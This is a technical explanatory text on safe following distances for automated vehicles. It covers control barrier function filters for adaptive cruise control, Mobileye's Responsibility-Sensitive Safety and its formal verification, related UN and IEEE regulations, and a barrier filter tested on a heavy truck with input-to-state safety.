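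D ≥ v²/(2a) − v_l²/(2a_l) + 1.62a.

In the example, 1.62a is 4.0 m and the required gap is about 82 m. The gap comes closest to the 1.8-second minimum about 7.2 seconds into the stop, when the follower has slowed to 4.4 m/s. This formula applies when the follower is much faster than the leader or the leader can brake much harder. If both cars have the same braking limit and the follower is at most 1.8a faster, the gap is closest to the minimum at the start, and the ordinary rule D ≥ 1.8v suffices. A third expression covers some states in which the follower has the stronger brakes. *Supplemental material for "Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs"*, by Ames, Xu and colleagues, works through each case.

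They also give a simpler and more cautious formula, which keeps the headway for the initial speed until the car has stopped. It replaces 1.62a with 1.8v, so the required gap in the example is 118 m, and the car would stop 39.6 m behind the leader. The table below compares the required gaps for a follower at 22 m/s and a leader at 10 m/s.

| Follower's braking limit | Assumption about the leader | Formula | Required gap (m) |
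|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.8v | 39.6 |
| 0.25 g | Keeps its speed | 2014 | 69.0 |
| 0.25 g | Brakes at up to 0.25 g | Exact | 82.3 |
| 0.25 g | Brakes at up to 0.25 g | Simple | 117.9 |
| 0.25 g | Brakes at up to 0.8 g | Exact | 96.3 |
| 0.8 g | Brakes at up to 0.8 g | Exact | 39.6 |

The last row shows that the gaps are long because braking is limited to a comfortable level. Two cars that can both brake at 0.8 g, typical of an emergency stop on a dry road, need no more than the half-speedometer distance here.

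### Why no larger set would work

The exact set is the largest possible one under the simplified model. To prove this, suppose the gap is smaller than the exact formula requires and the leader brakes at its limit. Whatever the follower does, at each later moment it is at least as fast and at least as far forward as it would be under full braking. At the tightest moment, its gap is therefore no larger, and its required headway no smaller, than in the calculation above, so it breaks the rule under any controller.

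Conversely, if the gap is large enough, full braking keeps the rule against every leader that respects its own limit, because a leader that brakes less is further ahead at each moment. The barrier condition confirms this. Where the exact formula above applies, differentiating the new margin gives

dh/dt = v_l(1 + a_L/a_l) − v(1 + u/a).

Under full braking, u = −a and the second term is zero. The first term is never negative because a_L is never below −a_l. So there is always a permitted command that keeps h from falling.

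A filter that does not measure the leader's acceleration can use the worst-case value. The first term is then zero, and the condition becomes u ≤ −a + aαh/v, the same formula as for a robot joint with a braking-distance set. At a gap of 100 m, with α = 1 per second, the follower in the example has to brake at about 0.5 m/s². If the filter measured that the leader was holding its speed, it would allow the follower to accelerate at up to 0.6 m/s².

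The guarantee still holds when air resistance is ignored, because drag helps the follower brake. The assumed limit on the leader's braking matters much more. Suppose both cars are travelling at 22 m/s, 39.6 m apart, which the exact set allows if both braking limits are 0.25 g. If the leader then makes an emergency stop at 0.8 g while the follower keeps to its comfort limit, the follower hits the stationary leader at almost 12 m/s. With the correct limit for the leader, the formula would have required a gap of 72 m. The derivation also assumes that the follower starts braking at the same instant as the leader, whereas Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the subject of the next section, includes a response time.

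The invariance theorem requires the command to vary regularly with the state, but in their 2016 paper Ames and colleagues could not show that it does once they added the force limits.

### Simulated cars and model cars

In their 2016 simulations, Ames and colleagues compared the plain headway barrier with both repaired versions. The follower started at 18 m/s, 150 m behind a leader at 10 m/s, with a set speed of 22 m/s. The plain version kept the headway but exceeded the limit of 0.25 g during both acceleration and braking. The repaired versions stayed within the limit and kept the headway throughout, but they reached the set speed more slowly and braked earlier. The car followed more closely with the exact set than with the simple one.

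The 2014 simulations showed the same pattern with limits of 0.3 g and a leader at a constant 50 km/h. In all these tests, the simulated car followed practically the same equations as the filter's model, so the tests check the derivation but give little evidence of what happens when the model is wrong.

In *Adaptive Cruise Control*, Mehra, Ma and colleagues (2015) tested the merged program on model cars. A person controlled the one-eighth-scale lead car by hand, and a 9 kg, one-fifth-scale car followed it. Booms attached both cars to a central shaft, so they drove in a circle. A sensor on the shaft measured the distance between them, and a computer in the following car solved the program up to 200 times a second.

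The follower had no brake and could slow down only through friction and drag. Mehra and colleagues also allowed the program to violate the comfort limits, but with a far higher penalty than for missing the speed goal. The program therefore always had a mathematical solution, but the car could not carry out a command to brake hard. They report that the headway margin was "predominantly positive" and conclude that the rule was properly enforced. Under the theorem, however, the margin should never become negative. They attribute the differences from their simulation to calibration errors, sensing delays and an incomplete model of the car. The experiment shows that a small onboard computer can run the program in real time, but it is weak evidence for the guarantee. A later section describes tests on full-size vehicles.

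### Barriers that go to infinity and barriers that go to zero

The early papers enforced the headway with a reciprocal barrier, a function B that grows to infinity as the car approaches the boundary of the safe set. The simplest choice is B = 1/h, and the condition is

dB/dt ≤ γ/B,

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, B is small and may grow quickly. Near it, B is large and may hardly grow at all. The now usual kind, which uses h itself, is called a zeroing barrier.

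Substituting B = 1/h into the reciprocal condition gives dh/dt ≥ −γh³. With α and γ both equal to 1, a zeroing barrier lets a margin of 5.4 m shrink at up to 5.4 m/s, while a reciprocal barrier lets it shrink at up to 157 m/s. At a margin of 0.1 m, the limits are 0.1 m/s for the zeroing barrier and 0.001 m/s for the reciprocal barrier. In the example with the leader at 10 m/s, the reciprocal filter would not start braking until the margin had fallen to 2.3 m, and would then have to brake much harder.

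In their 2016 simulations, Ames and colleagues found that both kinds of barrier satisfied all the limits with the repaired sets, but the zeroing barriers produced smoother acceleration. They suspect this is because a reciprocal barrier can respond extremely sharply to small changes of state near the boundary, but they describe their experience as limited.

The more important difference appears when the model is wrong. If a disturbance pushes the car across the boundary, a zeroing barrier still pulls it back, but a reciprocal barrier cannot. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) explains this by noting that there are "two sides of zero" but only one side of infinity. Mehra and colleagues used the reciprocal barrier B = 1/h on their model car and had to add a separate instruction that set the target speed to zero whenever B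 was negative. The command a reciprocal barrier requires can also grow without bound as the car approaches the boundary.

Xu and colleagues tested the zeroing barrier on a road whose slope the filter did not know. The slope varied between 10% uphill and 10% downhill over a cycle of 20 seconds, and the command had no limit. A steady downhill slope θ adds gθ to the follower's acceleration, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so the margin falls 1.8gθ faster than the filter expects. The pull back towards the set balances this when αh = −1.8gθ. The margin can therefore settle no lower than

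h = −1.8gθ/α.

With α = 5 per second and a slope of 10%, the bound is −0.353 m, and the simulated margin stayed just above it. At 40%, which is steeper than any street in the world, the bound would be −1.4 m. A larger α reduces the violation, but in the simulations it also required harder braking.

*Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) still uses the example, with the margin h = D − 1.8v, and has the controller learn an unknown resistance force while the vehicle is moving. A filter without learning must always allow for the worst-case resistance, so it rules out some acceleration or braking that would be safe.

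### Other remedies for an unsolvable program

Researchers must derive the repaired set again for each machine, so some change the program instead. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems* (2020) introduced barrier functions that adapt to changing braking limits and demonstrated them on cruise control. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Taylor-Lagrange Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (2026) varies how far ahead the controller applies its safety condition. The controller tries a list of time intervals from longest to shortest, solving one quadratic program for each, until it finds one with a solution. In the paper's cruise-control simulations with tight braking limits, this kept the program solvable in cases where a fixed interval did not.

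Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026), in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay*, treat the braking limit as a second barrier. Their filter chooses how fast the command changes, which makes the command part of the state, with its own margin to the limit. When a car is catching up with the vehicle ahead, the headway condition may set a minimum rate at which braking must increase, while the braking limit sets a maximum rate. The program has a solution exactly when the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Kiss and colleagues derive the corresponding test for any number of commands and demonstrate it on a cruise controller whose margin includes the stopping distance.

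None of these methods can keep the headway rule once the follower is too close to brake in time. In the example at 45 m, the car breaks the rule even if it immediately brakes at its limit, so the program would have to start braking earlier, as it does with the repaired set.

### A more realistic car under Euro NCAP protocols

*Adaptive Cruise Control Euro NCAP validation using CLF-CBF and Model-Free control law* (Preto, Brugnolli and Angélico, 2024) tested a merged program of this type in CarSim, a commercial simulator that includes tyres, suspension and gear changes. The scenarios came from the 2020 protocols of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. The program calculated a desired acceleration, and a lower-level controller worked the pedals to produce it. That controller continually estimated how the car responded, so it did not need a detailed vehicle model.

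The researchers used a headway of 2 seconds, a braking limit of 5 m/s² and a radar range of 140 m. They kept the margin h = D − 2v, without a term for braking distance. They chose some values, including the headway and the radar range, to bring the system close to its limits.

In one group of tests, the car approached a stationary target at speeds between 70 and 130 km/h. The margin stayed positive in the first six runs. In the seventh it became negative and then recovered, and the car stopped without a collision. The exact braking set predicts this result if the seventh run was at 130 km/h. For a headway of 2 seconds, the term 1.62a becomes 2a, or 10 m, and the braking distance from 130 km/h is 130.4 m. The car therefore needs 140.4 m to obey the headway rule throughout the stop, but the radar detects the target at 140 m. At 120 km/h the car needs only 121 m.

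Preto and colleagues' choice of decay rate is harder to defend. They calculate an upper limit of 0.43 per second and then use 0.00005 to be safe. The limit comes from the state in which the car is driving at 130 km/h, 130.4 m from a stationary target. In that state, a rate of 0.43 requires braking at exactly 5 m/s², and a smaller rate requires harder braking. A rate of 0.00005 requires almost 18 m/s², which exceeds the braking limit.

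With such a small rate, the barrier condition lets h fall only very slowly, so the car brakes at its limit whenever it closes in on a detected vehicle at more than about 10 m/s, however large the gap. This early full braking is cautious and produces the good results, but the invariance theorem does not cover it, because no permitted input satisfies the barrier condition in these states.

Other scenarios begin outside the safe set. In one, a vehicle travelling at 70 km/h moves into the lane of a car travelling at 120 km/h, 1.5 seconds before they would collide. The gap is then about 21 m, while the headway rule requires 67 m. Preto and colleagues added a recovery rule for such states that brakes at the full 5 m/s² until the margin is positive again, which they call the only reasonable policy.

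Full braking is right when a collision is close, but a driver who is only following too closely could recover more gently. *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control* (2026) has the follower restore its headway by a set deadline. The permitted violation shrinks to zero by the deadline, and a formula is used to check in advance whether the car can raise the margin h that fast within its limits. In the cruise-control example, the follower starts with h = −13.2 behind a slower leader. The shortest feasible deadline is 18.79 seconds, and with one of 19.73 seconds the simulated car recovered on time within its limits.

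In the hardest Euro NCAP scenario, the car is travelling at 55 km/h, 12 m behind a vehicle at 50 km/h. The vehicle ahead starts to brake at 6 m/s², which is harder than the following car is allowed to brake. The margin is −18.6 m at the start. In the simulation, the system requested full braking for about three seconds, after which the margin was positive again. If the car immediately braked to a stop at 5 m/s², 4.7 m would remain between the two vehicles. At 55 km/h, the car covers that distance in 0.3 seconds, so a longer delay before braking would cause a collision.

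## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a following-distance rule for self-driving cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) allows for the follower's response time, which the braking sets for cruise control do not. Mobileye, an Israeli company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed RSS in 2017 for automated cars that share the road with human drivers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) bases RSS on five everyday rules: do not hit the car in front (the following-distance rule), do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

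Mobileye's researchers wanted a mathematical rule because they thought it would take too long to show that a car is safe by test driving it. Human drivers in the United States have roughly one fatal crash per million hours of driving. To show that an automated car has a thousandth of that rate, a company would have to drive it for about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and start again after every change to the planning software.

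RSS does not depend on how the car plans its manoeuvres, so engineers can use it as a safety filter, with the planning software as the nominal controller. RSS covers only driving decisions, so hardware failures and sensor errors need separate treatment, as they do in industrial robots.

### The minimum distance

Under RSS, the gap between two cars is safe if it is large enough to prevent a collision in the worst case. In that case, the leader suddenly brakes at its limit a_l until it stops. The follower accelerates at a_acc during its response time ρ, then brakes at the rate a until it stops. If the gap is too small to prevent a collision in this case, the situation is dangerous.

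During the response time, the follower covers vρ + ½a_accρ² and reaches the speed v + a_accρ. Its braking distance from that speed is (v + a_accρ)²/(2a). Meanwhile the leader covers v_l²/(2a_l) before it stops, and this reduces the gap the follower needs:

d_min = vρ + ½a_accρ² + (v + a_accρ)²/(2a) − v_l²/(2a_l).

If the result is negative, d_min is zero. Suppose the follower drives at 22 m/s and the leader at 10 m/s. The response time is 1 second, the follower may accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², and the leader can brake at 8 m/s².

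| Part | Calculation | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel at the present speed while reacting | 22 × 1 | 22.00 |
| Extra travel from accelerating | ½ × 2 × 1² | 1.00 |
| Follower's braking distance from 24 m/s | 24² / (2 × 4) | 72.00 |
| Leader's braking distance | 10² / (2 × 8) | −6.25 |
| Minimum distance | | 88.75 |

Without the response time, the result would be 54.25 m. The one-second delay adds 34.5 m, because the car travels 23 m during that second and then needs an extra 11.5 m to stop from a higher speed.

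If both cars drive at 22 m/s, RSS requires a gap of at least 64.75 m, a time headway of 2.9 seconds. The half-speedometer rule requires 39.6 m at that speed, and the two-second rule that many drivers learn requires 44 m. With a response time of half a second, RSS would require 47.1 m.

The safe distance also depends heavily on a_l, the assumed maximum braking of the car ahead. A follower cannot know exactly how hard that car can brake, so a cautious designer would assume a high value. If the designer assumes unlimited braking, the last term vanishes and the follower must stay 95 m behind any leader in this example, as if the leader were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that such a value would prevent normal traffic flow, and that regulators should set reasonable values for all the parameters. They allow different values for human drivers and automated cars, and for wet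 or icy roads.

### Acting at the boundary

The safety margin is h = D − d_min, where D is the gap, and a situation is dangerous when h is negative. The follower must then make what RSS calls a proper response. During the response time ρ, it may do anything except accelerate at more than a_acc. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least a until the situation is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the situation is safe.

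This resembles the simple filter based on Nagumo's theorem, which leaves the nominal controller alone until the machine reaches the boundary. A barrier filter with the same h would intervene earlier and more gradually. If the leader may brake at its limit at any moment, the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −αh becomes

u ≤ (αh − v) / (ρ + (v + a_accρ)/a).

For a follower at 22 m/s, the denominator is 7 seconds. The following table compares the two rules when the leader is travelling at 10 m/s and α = 1 per second.

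| Gap (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest acceleration, RSS (m/s²) | Highest acceleration, barrier condition (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 31.25 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 110 | 21.25 | 2 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 11.25 | 2 | −1.5 |
| 90 | 1.25 | 2 | −3.0 |
| 85 | −3.75 | −4, after the response time | −3.7 |

Inside the set, the barrier filter never has to brake harder than 4 m/s². At the boundary it has to brake at 3.1 m/s², or at 1.7 m/s² if it measures that the leader is holding its speed. But it has to act without delay, whereas the RSS rule allows for a response delay.

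Because of that delay, the set h ≥ 0 is not forward invariant under RSS. Suppose the gap is exactly 88.75 m when the leader starts to brake at 8 m/s². One second later, the leader has slowed to 2 m/s, the follower has sped up to 24 m/s, and the gap is 71.75 m. At these speeds d_min is 109.25 m, so h has fallen to −37.5 m. The follower can still stop in time, because its braking distance of 72 m equals the gap plus the 0.25 m the leader will still travel.

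The follower therefore always stays within the larger braking set, D ≥ v²/(2a) − v_l²/(2a_l). The RSS distance is a trigger placed far enough inside this set to leave time for the response. A car need not use all of that time. According to Mobileye, the automated car brakes as soon as the gap falls below the minimum.

### The proof and its machine-checked version

The proof that the follower never hits the car ahead divides the drive into intervals that each begin in a safe situation.

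1. The follower starts driving only when the situation is safe, and it cannot have hit anyone from behind while standing still.
2. A collision cannot occur without a dangerous situation first. If none arises, there is nothing more to prove.
3. At the moment when a situation becomes dangerous, the gap equals the minimum distance. By the definition of that distance, the proper response prevents a collision until the situation is safe again or the follower has stopped.
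4. If the situation is safe again, a new interval begins. If the follower has stopped, it waits, and the next interval begins when it may start driving.

The argument assumes that the leader never brakes harder than a_l and never reverses, and that the follower can brake at a.

When several cars are nearby, the automated car calculates a limit on its acceleration for each of them and obeys the lowest. These limits cannot contradict each other because they are all upper limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the rule to avoid such contradictions. If RSS also required a car to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car between two others might have to accelerate and brake at the same time, which is the same problem a robot arm has when its limits conflict.

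Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the following-distance proof with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about systems combining software decisions with continuous motion. In their model, the controller repeatedly compares the gap with the minimum distance. If the gap is large enough, the controller may choose any acceleration within the car's limits. Otherwise, it must brake. The cars then move for at most the response time before the next decision. The proof covers every controller that fits this description, including learned ones.

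Its central step is to find a condition that remains true after each repetition. In words, the point where the follower would stop must not lie beyond the point where the leader would stop. This is the braking set again. (The printed distance formula contains a slip: the term for acceleration during the response time lacks the factor ρ². Anyone who reuses it should take the distance from the 2017 paper.)

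Strauss and Mitsch also proved that if the initial gap is any smaller than d_min, some permitted behaviour of the two cars ends in a collision. Two more theorems cover cars that drive towards each other in the same lane.

To connect the proof with real software, the researchers translated the model into Python in steps that preserve safety, and derived monitors that compare a running program with the model. In one simulated test, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have started its proper response. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when braking could still have prevented the crash that followed. The proof does not cover tyre friction or sideways motion. Sideways motion is harder to verify because a car can change from drifting left to drifting right without stopping in between.

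### When the follower has the better brakes

The formula compares only where the two cars stop. That is enough if the leader brakes harder than the follower, because once the leader is slower, it stays slower, and the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped. If the follower brakes harder, the gap can be smallest partway through the stop and then grow again.

Sidorenko, Fedorov and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Complete Safety Framework for Longitudinal Driving*, derived the correct distance for this case. Take a leader at 18 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s² and a follower at 15 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s². The response time is 1 second, during which the follower accelerates at 3 m/s². The RSS formula gives

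15 + 1.5 + 18²/12 − 18²/8 = 3.0 m.

After one second, the leader has slowed to 14 m/s, the follower has reached 18 m/s, and the gap has shrunk by 0.5 m. The follower is closing in at 4 m/s, and its stronger brakes reduce this by 2 m/s every second. It gains another 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 m before the speeds match, so the cars need an initial gap of 4.5 m. With a gap of 3.0 m, the follower hits the leader about 1.8 seconds after the leader starts to brake, at a closing speed of 2.4 m/s.

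The original proof excludes this case because it assumes that the follower's guaranteed braking is weaker than the leader's maximum braking, and here it is stronger. But this assumption appears only in the proof, not in the definition of the safe distance or the statement of the formula, so an engineer who copied the formula could easily miss it. Strauss and Mitsch list it as a precondition.

Whether the case matters in practice depends on how designers choose a_l. If they assume the same high value for every leader, the follower's guaranteed braking will normally be lower. With 8 m/s² for the leader in this example, the formula gives 23.25 m, far more than the 4.5 m needed. The problem arises if the car estimates each leader's braking to follow more closely, for example behind a heavily loaded truck. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher braking value for automated cars, which brings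 the two braking values closer together.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, had already discovered such mid-braking collisions and proposed a correction. If the follower has the stronger brakes and is faster at the end of the response time, they calculate the gap lost until the two speeds match. Sidorenko and colleagues found that this correction lacks a condition and can require too long a distance. In the same example with a response time of 2 seconds, it requires 38.2 m when 32.2 m is enough. The speeds would match only 5.5 seconds after the follower starts to brake, but the leader stops after 2.5 seconds and the follower after 3.5, so the correction counts motion that never takes place. In this example, the longer distance is necessary only for response times between about 0.4 and 1.3 seconds.

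RSS assumes that the follower accelerates throughout the response time, which few cars would do. In the same paper, Sidorenko and colleagues prove that designers can instead use any upper bound on the acceleration the car's controller commands during that time, which can safely shorten the distance. In the example with speeds of 22 and 10 m/s, a car that certainly does not accelerate while reacting needs 76.25 m instead of 88.75 m.

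### Hills, ice and unknown brakes

Koopman and colleagues, including Weast, who worked at Intel, also examined whether a car can know the numbers that go into the formula. Intel funded the study, and its Mobileye test cars were using RSS. The researchers nevertheless concluded that RSS cannot guarantee safety in some situations.

A car's braking depends on the friction coefficient μ between tyres and road and on the slope. On a road that descends at an angle θ, the highest possible deceleration is

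g(μ cos θ − sin θ).

With μ = 0.8, a typical friction coefficient for dry asphalt, the car can brake at up to 7.8 m/s² on level ground and 6.8 m/s² on a 10% descent. With μ = 0.1, as on ice, the limit is 1 m/s² on level ground and practically zero on the same descent, so the brakes can't slow the car.

A downhill slope increases the required distance even on a dry road. If the slope reduces both cars' braking by 1 m/s² in the example at 22 m/s, the minimum distance rises from 65 to 84 m. Curves have a similar effect because the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car. At 22 m/s in a bend with a radius of 100 m, turning requires 4.8 m/s² of lateral acceleration. If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total, 6.4 m/s² remains for braking.

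How hard the leader can brake is also uncertain. Most cars cannot brake harder than 1 g, but better tyres or brakes fitted later can raise the limit, and Koopman and colleagues doubt that any fixed value holds for every car on the road. The follower's own brakes may overheat, get wet or wear out, and an error in estimating the follower's braking has a larger effect. At 22 m/s, the required distance grows by 6 m if the leader can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8. It grows by 24 m if the follower manages only 3 m/s² instead of 4.

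Assuming the worst value for every parameter would make the following distance too long to be useful on most days. Koopman and colleagues calculated a distance of more than half a kilometre for two cars at 25 m/s, with the follower on ice and the leader on a good surface. Two cars on the same road can differ in grip this way, since the leader may brake on a cleared track while the follower's tyres are on ice slightly to one side.

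Their remedy is to divide the conditions a car may meet into many small classes, which they call micro operational design domains. One class might be a dry, fairly flat motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and another a hill with patches of ice. Engineers calculate a worst-case distance for each class, and the car uses its sensors, maps and weather data to select a class. Near freezing, for instance, it would switch to an ice class before a bridge, even if it had not detected any ice.

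The proof then holds within each class. The remaining uncertainty, whether the car has chosen the right class, is easier to manage. If a car brakes on dry asphalt and reaches ice halfway through the stop, it chose its following distance using the wrong class and cannot make up the shortfall afterwards. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of switching between classes to future work.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow different values for wet or icy roads, which is a simpler version of the same idea, but they do not explain how the car finds out which values apply. Strauss and Mitsch mention later work that extends RSS to slopes and changing road conditions.

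### Responsibility for a crash

No rule for one car can prevent every crash. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, surrounded by other cars, cannot stop one of them from driving into it. Mobileye's researchers therefore claim only that a car which follows RSS never causes a crash. They base this on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and present RSS as a precise interpretation of that duty.

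These definitions determine who is responsible for a crash. The situation always becomes dangerous before a crash, and from that moment each road user has a proper response to carry out. Anyone who fails to do so is responsible. If everyone always responds properly, no crashes occur, a result the 2017 paper calls "utopia".

Suppose a car cuts in 20 m ahead of the automated car, with both travelling at 22 m/s. The minimum distance is 64.75 m, so h is suddenly −44.75 m. The following-distance proof does not apply because the two cars were never at a safe following distance in the same lane. Under RSS, the other driver must stop moving sideways and would be responsible for a crash, because the sideways distance became unsafe last. The automated car must still brake or swerve if it can avoid the crash without causing another.

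The assumptions about other road users also determine who is responsible. A leader's proper response includes not braking harder than a_l. Suppose two cars travel at 22 m/s, 64.75 m apart, and the leader brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid a child, although the assumed limit is 8 m/s². In the worst case, the follower hits the stationary leader at about 5 m/s. The leader is responsible under RSS's definitions, but many people would disagree, and a court need not adopt the company's interpretation of the law. This is a good reason for regulators, not manufacturers, to set the values, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose.

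The claim of never causing a crash also covers only the planning software. If a sensor misses the car ahead, the automated car may hit it even if the software applied every rule correctly to the data it received. The 2017 paper treats sensing errors in a separate statistical model.

### Standards and official rules

Mobileye reports that the China ITS Industry Alliance's standard 0116-2019 adopts the RSS concepts of minimum safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response.

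IEEE, an international engineering association, took a more general approach in its standard IEEE 2846-2022. The standard defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, which developers must consider when they design a safety model. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of a pedestrian beside the road. A driver would not normally expect the pedestrian to jump in front of the car, and the assumptions built into an automated car need a similar limit. The standard does not require a particular technology, so developers can use RSS or another model.

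Developers still need values for these assumptions. IEEE (2024) describes IEEE 3321, a recommended practice published that year, as guidance on finding and validating values for different situations. It adds that compliance does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. An amendment to the main standard followed in 2025.

The United Nations has a binding rule with an explicit distance. UN Regulation No. 157 applies to automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorway-like roads without further input from the driver. It entered into force in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h for the system. United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the amended version, which allows up to 130 km/h. In the text that Lexploria, a legal database, reproduces, the minimum following distance is

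d_min = v · t_front,

where t_front is a minimum time gap from a table and depends on the car's speed. With a gap of 1.6 seconds, for example, a car at 60 km/h has to stay 26.7 m behind the vehicle in front. RSS with the values used above would require about 44 m if both cars travelled at that speed.

The official formula has the same form as the headway rule for cruise control and doesn't depend on the lead car's speed or either car's brakes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, an expert from Korea told the UN working group in 2021 that the time gaps came from traffic rules.

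The regulation also allows the gap to shrink below the minimum temporarily, for example when another vehicle cuts in or the vehicle ahead slows down. The car must then restore the gap at the next opportunity, without braking harshly unless an emergency manoeuvre is necessary.

The regulation also prohibits the system from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". If braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision, the situation counts as an imminent collision risk, and the system may carry out an emergency manoeuvre. These clauses resemble Mobileye's distinction between causing a crash and being in one, but they give no formula for deciding which collisions are foreseeable.

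Newer rules for fully automated driving rely even less on fixed distances. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) quotes an early European draft that required a car to leave "sufficient space" behind the vehicle in front but gave no number. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for such systems in June 2026. These are UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation, No. 26.

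Under these rules a manufacturer presents a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for the market. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft did not prescribe a single performance threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the group that wrote the rules said the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in traffic than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A manufacturer could include an RSS proof in its safety case, but would also have to defend its chosen braking and response-time values.

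Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries party to the underlying agreement on 30 July 2026. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months (by the end of January 2027).

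## A heavy truck that follows another vehicle: disturbances and delay

RSS accounts for a late reaction with a single number, the response time. On a real vehicle, the engine and brakes respond both late and inaccurately. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the California Institute of Technology, including Orosz and Ames, saw how much this matters when they fitted a barrier filter to a heavy truck. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes how the filter failed and how the researchers corrected it.

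### The truck and its filter

The vehicle was an International ProStar+, a heavy American tractor unit, without its trailer. A person steered while a computer controlled the engine and brakes. The truck and the vehicle ahead each carried a radio unit with satellite positioning and motion sensors, so the truck received the leader's position, speed and acceleration. Cruise control that uses such radio data is called connected cruise control. Its main advantage is that it can use the leader's acceleration, which radar measures poorly.

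The nominal controller requests the acceleration

u_nom = 0.4(V − v) + 0.5(v_l − v),

where v and v_l are the speeds of truck and leader. V = 0.8(D − 5) is the speed that suits the gap D, up to a maximum of 20 m/s. At 16 m/s (58 km/h) the truck therefore aims for a gap of 25 m.

The safety margin is h = D − ρ, with the required gap

ρ = 2 + 1.1v + 0.6v_l + 0.03(v² − v·v_l − v_l²).

This is a smooth approximation of the braking sets for cruise control. When both vehicles drive at 16 m/s, ρ is 21.5 m and the truck has a margin of 3.5 m. The decay rate α is 0.1 per second. As with the car, the filter passes on the smaller of the requested acceleration and the highest safe one.

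In the test, the leader braked hard from 16 m/s. To make every run identical, the researchers recorded this manoeuvre once and sent the recording to the truck as if it were live. A real vehicle drove ahead of the truck only to make the result visible.

### What happened with real brakes

In simulation, h fell below zero under the nominal controller alone, and adding the filter prevented this. On the real truck, h fell below zero in every run, with or without the filter.

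Alan and colleagues show the depth of the violation only as a curve, but we can estimate it from their later runs. With a weak version of the correction described below, h fell by about 7.5 m during the same stop. With the plain filter, h started at about 3.5 m, so it probably reached −4 m or lower.

In the filter's model, the truck carries out the commanded acceleration at once. The real truck responded with a delay, and its acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 m/s². If the truck brakes 4 m/s² less than commanded for half a second, it ends up 2 m/s too fast. At around 16 m/s, each extra metre per second reduces h by 1.6 m, so this error alone reduces h by more than 3 m. When the researchers added the measured difference to their simulation, the simulated filter failed in the same way, which is good evidence that they had found the cause.

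They could have modelled the engine, gearbox and brakes in detail, but the filter would have become much more complicated. They treated the difference as an unknown disturbance d instead:

dv/dt = u + d, with |d| ≤ δ.

From the measurements they chose δ = 4.5 m/s², slightly more than the largest difference they had seen.

### Input-to-state safety

A disturbance of this size leaves the plain filter with almost no guarantee. In the notation of the quadratic program, the filter enforces a + b·u ≥ 0, where b describes how strongly h responds to the command u. The disturbance can make h fall up to |b|δ faster than predicted so, as with the car on an unknown slope, the margin h can sink to −|b|δ/α. For the truck at 16 m/s, |b| is 1.58 and the margin can sink to −71 m.

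Designers could keep the original set invariant by subtracting |b|δ from the condition. The truck would then have to allow for the full 4.5 m/s² at all times, and at a steady 16 m/s it would stay more than 90 m behind the leader.

Input-to-state safety is a weaker guarantee, under which the machine stays in a larger set whose size depends on the disturbance. Romdlony and Jayawardhana introduced the notion in 2016, and Kolathaya and Ames applied it to barrier functions in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018). The filter enforces a stricter condition,

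a + b·u ≥ |b|²/ε,

where ε is a positive number that the designer chooses. With the disturbance at its worst, the real rate of change of h satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −αh + |b|²/ε − |b|δ.

Completing the square gives

|b|²/ε − |b|δ = (|b|/√ε − δ√ε/2)² − εδ²/4.

The squared bracket is never negative, so

dh/dt ≥ −αh − εδ²/4.

This is the ordinary barrier condition for the shifted function h + εδ²/(4α). By the proof for the undisturbed machine, the shifted function stays non-negative if it starts non-negative. The invariant set is therefore

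h ≥ −εδ²/(4α).

Doubling the disturbance quadruples the possible violation, and halving ε halves it. The filter does not contain δ, so engineers can build it before they know the disturbance. They need δ only to calculate how far h may fall.

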